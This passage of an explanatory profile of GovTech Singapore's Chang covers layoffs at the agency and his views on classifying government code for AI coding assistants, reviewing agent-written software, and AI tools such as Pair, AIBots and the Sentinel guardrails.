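The Amalgamated Union of Statutory Board Employees said GovTech had told it early and explored alternatives with it. The union negotiated three months' extra pay on top of one month's salary for each year of service, up to 25 years. In August, Lau conceded that the waiting had been hard on staff and said GovTech would try to shorten it. HSEU, a healthcare workers' union, reported that she also said contract workers in project and vendor management were likely to be affected.

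It is too early to say how the people who lost their jobs will fare. EconoTimes' *Wong Seeks Wider Government Tech Role as 36 GovTech Officers Leave* (2026) reported that 36 of the first 93 had left, and that 11 of those 36 had found new jobs by 30 October.

#### Chang's part in it

Neither Chng's letter nor the ministry's reply names Chang. Chng wrote that he and "the GovTech leadership team" had made the decisions, and Lau had told staff in May that the executive committee agreed on what GovTech needed to become. Chang is a member of that committee, but neither Chng nor Lau described what any individual member did.

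Most of the job losses also seem to fall outside his divisions. The first phase covered six teams posted to agencies and one central function, which Chng didn't identify. He expected the later phases to cover the rest of the posted teams. The posted teams belong to Government Digital Transformation, under Bernard Toh, another deputy chief executive.

But Chang had publicly described the same problem almost two years earlier. In a September 2024 article, he traced the loss of skill to posted teams that ran their projects through vendors, and said GovTech was reorganising in response. He didn't mention layoffs. He also seems to have expected vendors to keep a larger share of the work on critical systems than Chng did in the letter. Lau has since told Parliament, however, that GovTech will keep working "very, very closely" with vendors.

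## What has he said about AI in government?

Most of Chang's public statements about AI deal with which tools public officers should have and how to keep the results safe. His most specific proposal is that governments should classify their code, as they already classify their data.

He made this argument on 19 May 2026 at Industry Engagement, an annual event where GovTech tells technology companies about its plans. GovTech Singapore's programme, *Industry Engagement (IE) 2026*, lists his presentation but gives no details, and GovTech doesn't seem to have published his slides. The main account of the presentation is GovInsider's *Governments spent years classifying data. Now they need to classify codes too*.

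### Classifying code

Governments label data by sensitivity, and the label determines how officials must handle it. For code, they have mostly relied on people to check it for security flaws and sensitive content. Chang argued that human review can't keep pace with AI coding agents, which write thousands of lines within minutes. "We cannot do this without proper code classification", he said.

GovInsider didn't name any categories. Chang explained the idea more fully in *From vibe coding to agentic engineering*, an undated article that seems to be from about the same time, since it discusses many of the same topics. He wrote that code should not have the same classification as the data in its system, because code is typically lower risk.

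The database of a benefits payment system, for example, holds people's incomes and family circumstances, but the system's code may contain little more than the rules for calculating payments, which could already be public. A cloud-based coding assistant sends code to an outside company's computers, so engineers may not be able to use one if the code has the same classification as the database. If the code has its own, lower classification, they can use the assistant as long as it can't reach the data.

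Chang wrote that GovTech teams already use the scheme. The tier of the code determines the guardrails on AI tools, and there is an audit trail to show that teams complied. GovTech doesn't seem to have published the tiers or what each one permits. The nearest thing is advice from Ng, Fauzi and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing the Potential of Gen-AI Coding Assistants in Public Sector Software Development*, a GovTech study that covers two cases:

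- For code classified as "Open", developers can use assistants in the cloud, such as GitHub Copilot.
- For confidential code, agencies should consider assistants that they host themselves, such as Code Llama, so that the code stays on their own systems.

The current tiers may be different. In *Building better, faster* (2026), published two days after Chang's talk, GovTech Singapore wrote that engineers could use Copilot and Claude Code depending on their role and the sensitivity of the code, but did not specify which code qualified. The scheme already existed by then, since *GovTech Innovation Day 2025* lists a session by GovTech engineer Hunter Nield that covered code classification as an existing agency initiative.

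The study helps to explain why GovTech wanted more of its code to qualify. Ng and colleagues gave Copilot to 70 developers for four months from October 2023. The 40 who answered a survey estimated that they spent 22% less time coding and were 24% more productive at it. Since developers spend about half their time coding, the researchers put the overall gain at 12%, or about five hours a week. These figures rest on the developers' own estimates, and the study had no comparison group. Many of the developers saw no significant improvement in security.

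#### What classification leaves open

Nobody seems to have published a detailed criticism of the scheme, perhaps because so little of it is public. But "typically lower risk" allows for exceptions. A programmer may have left a password in the code, or the code may show how a system detects fraud. Whoever chooses the tier has to notice such exceptions first.

Chang said that Claude Code running on a model in Singapore with read-only access carries very different risks from Copilot running on an overseas model with broad access, so a label on the code can't settle the question alone. He also wrote that the policy for code that GovTech develops but another agency owns was still unclear and was holding up work. This is a large gap because GovTech builds so much for other agencies.

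Classifying code by sensitivity also doesn't show that the code is correct. The benefit rules in the example may be public, but a mistake in them could still leave thousands of people underpaid. Chang proposes varying the amount of review according to how much harm a failure would cause and how much the system would cost to rebuild. For low-risk software, engineers might check the specification and the tests instead of reading every line. He wants people to keep reviewing high-risk national systems. He admits that it is hard to tell which systems are really low-risk.

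GovTech has built an AI reviewer, Prelude, to help with this. Chang says engineers rated about half of its comments as a good catch or helpful. They still have to sort through many that aren't. GovTech is also talking to researchers about formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, though the specification itself can still be wrong.

### Software that is quick to write and slow to approve

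In the talk, Chang said that most Singapore agencies were experimenting at level 2 of a five-level scale of AI engineering. His article credits the scale to Dan Shapiro:

1. AI suggests code as a developer types.
2. An AI assistant carries out tasks with several steps, across many files.
3. An agent takes a job from the to-do list through to deployment, while people set the requirements and check the result.
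4. Several specialised agents design, write, test and deploy software together.
5. People describe the outcome they want, and agents build the whole system.

Chang doesn't think every team should aim for the highest level. Low-risk systems that are easy to rebuild could move towards level 3 or 4, but he would keep critical national infrastructure at level 2, with stronger governance.

Chang expects approval to become the main cause of delay. In his example, a team builds and tests a new public service in two weeks. The security review then takes three weeks, hosting approval a month and the data review two weeks, and the final sign-off needs a committee that meets once a quarter. If these steps happen in sequence, the reviews before the committee stage take more than four times as long as building and testing the service. Chang says he sees this pattern emerging but gives no measurements.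 He suggests approving some hosting environments in advance and letting people closer to the work make decisions that others audit later.

One of his own stories shows why the approvals exist. A product manager at GovTech spent a weekend building an internal tool with an AI coding assistant. It used real data and solved a problem his team had waited months for engineers to fix. But nobody had reviewed its security, it had no tests, and only the product manager knew it existed. Chang was excited at first, then worried. In May he said that such "citizen developers" had opened "a Pandora's box", because they might not understand the technology they were handling.

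He doesn't want to stop them. Under his plan, an officer registers a prototype in a central catalogue and runs it on approved government hosting, where Prelude scans it. Engineers take over if the idea wins approval and funding. The plan seems sensible, but it depends on officers registering tools they could more easily keep to themselves. Chang proposes to solve this by making the approved route the easiest one.

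He also worries about what engineers will forget. He once used Claude Code on a program he hadn't touched in months, and it found the right files, made the changes and ran the tests. Afterwards he realised he had approved the work without understanding it. He wrote that "fully trusting an LLM's answer is folly", but that it is wise to use one to find your way to an answer. He suggests that engineers write the specification before an agent writes the code and treat code review as a way to learn.

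In 2021 he called generating code with machine learning redundant. He now takes seriously the idea that specifications and records of past decisions will outlast code, which AI agents could regenerate when needed. But he is uneasy about this idea, because governments keep systems for decades and have to explain how they work. He thinks the code may still be the better record for long-lived systems with many special cases.

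On jobs, Chang is more hopeful about junior engineers than senior ones. He thinks juniors have fewer habits to unlearn, and he plans to keep hiring them. He says many senior engineers use AI tools within their old routines and then conclude that the tools don't help. He also asked how the government should plan its headcount if three people with AI might do the work of fifteen.

### Letting agencies experiment

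In an interview with Rutkowska published on Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants, Chang called his approach to AI adoption "thousand flowers bloom". GovTech encourages agencies to try AI for themselves, then builds central platforms for recurring needs. Apolitical also named Chang on its Government AI 100 for 2025.

The first part is largely education. Some officers who come to GovTech's workshops know nothing about AI or fear that it will take their jobs. To put them at ease, GovTech runs Prompt Royale, a game-show-style contest in which officers compete at writing instructions for AI models. More ambitious officers can join the hackathons.

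GovTech learned from the hackathons what to build centrally. Chang said that 12 of the 15 teams at a hackathon would often be working on summarising documents. GovTech responded with AIBots, which lets officers upload documents and get summaries or ask questions about them. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches the documents for relevant passages and gives them to a language model along with the question. This makes the answer more likely to reflect the agency's own rules, though the model can still misread them.

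The 12 teams duplicated one another's work, but they gave GovTech good evidence of demand before it spent money on a platform. The approach works less well for needs that officers don't think of at a hackathon, or that only a few agencies have. Chang said the biggest obstacle to getting projects beyond the pilot stage was a shortage of people with the right skills. A shared platform eases that shortage but doesn't remove it.

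By May 2026 he was talking about an "AI-native" government, in which services are designed around AI from the start. He pointed to Singapore's new National AI Council as a sign of support from the top, and said this was "not just talk". He also described the effort as a work in progress.

### Drafting replies to the public

Chang's other example of a shared platform helps officers answer letters and messages from the public. He didn't name it. It works like this:

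1. Someone writes to an agency with a question about a law, a policy or some everyday matter.
2. The platform generates a draft reply based on the question.
3. A public officer checks the draft and changes whatever needs changing.

Officers used to write these replies themselves, which was slow and caused delays when many people wrote in. Chang said GovTech had piloted the platform with a few agencies, apparently in 2024, and had it in full production in several systems by early 2025. He said it greatly improved response times but gave no figures. He also didn't say whether it looks up the relevant law or policy before drafting, which would affect how much the officer has to check.

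The officer's edit is the main safeguard. GovTech Singapore says in *What is Responsible AI?* (2025) that people oversee every AI-assisted decision that affects citizens. But an officer with a long queue of letters may approve a fluent draft too quickly, much as Chang approved code that he hadn't understood. In *Opening Address by MOS Jasmin Lau at AWS Public Sector Day Singapore*, Lau (2025) described a similar fear, that officials would let AI do two hours' work in ten minutes and find that their bosses didn't notice. It would help to know how often officers change the drafts and how many wrong answers still get through.

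### How many officers use the tools?

Chang gave his most detailed figures in a keynote at the 2024 Public Sector Day, which Roy Choudhury reported in *Government’s role important to ensure use of AI for public good*. They include figures for Pair, the assistant that officers use for writing and research.

| Tool | Chang's figures in 2024 | What they leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pair | 55,000 users in 148 agencies, half of them active | How often an "active" user uses it |
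| AIBots | 16,000 active users in 97 agencies | The same, and how accurate the chatbots are |
| AI in ServiceSG call centres | 40% more calls per agent, 750 hours freed per agent and 15,000 call summaries a month | The period for the 750 hours, and whether callers got better answers |

Roy Choudhury didn't say who measured any of this, but the user counts probably come from GovTech's own records. Singapore has about 150,000 public officers, according to The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026). On that basis, just over a third had used Pair by the time of the keynote, and fewer than one in five were active users. That was still quick adoption for a tool of this kind.

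The call-centre figures, for hotlines of the Ministry of Social and Family Development, may count the same benefit twice. The 750 hours are 40% of 1,875 hours, roughly a full working year, so they may just be the 40% increase in calls converted into hours. An agent can also take more calls by ending each one sooner, which isn't always good for the caller.

Newer figures for Pair and AIBots are hard to find. In September 2025 Lau called them "our daily companions" and said she used Pair at least twice a week. By November, GovTech Singapore described Pair as available on all government-issued devices. This suggests that Pair has spread since 2024, but it doesn't show how many people use it.

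### Sentinel and Litmus

GovTech has built two main services for making AI applications safer. The published descriptions don't credit Chang with designing them.

GovTech advises agencies to use Litmus to test an application for safety problems before launch. Sentinel is a set of guardrails for an application in use. According to GovTech Singapore's *Features & Roadmap*, it checks a model's inputs and outputs for leaks of sensitive data, toxic language and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text to make the model misbehave. The feature list doesn't show how many attacks Sentinel misses or how many harmless messages it blocks.

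In April 2026 GovTech's chief executive, Goh Wei Boon, said agencies could use approved commercial models through a platform with Sentinel built in (Thian, *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development*). This saves each agency from setting up its own filters. Agents need further controls because they can take actions as well as answer questions, and by June GovTech was developing a registry to track who owns each agent and what it does.

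### Has he spoken about the wider dangers of AI?

Chang took part in a panel called "Pushing Possibilities and Navigating Risks With AI" at STACKx, a GovTech conference, in 2023. Another speaker was Michael Zeller, who led the AI team at Temasek where Chang had worked. GovTech's programme gives the speakers' biographies but not what they said, and there doesn't seem to be a public recording or report of the discussion.

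The risks he discusses in his later statements come from building and running software. Besides discussing leaks and lost skills, he has asked who is liable when an AI agent introduces a security flaw: the developer who approved the code, the organisation that used the tool or the company that built the model. In writing about keeping government services running, he also said that systems able to modify themselves after a failure would raise questions that most governance rules can't yet handle. He wanted a way to undo such changes completely.

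He doesn't say in any of these statements whether he thinks advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe, and he doesn't seem to have published a view on this elsewhere.
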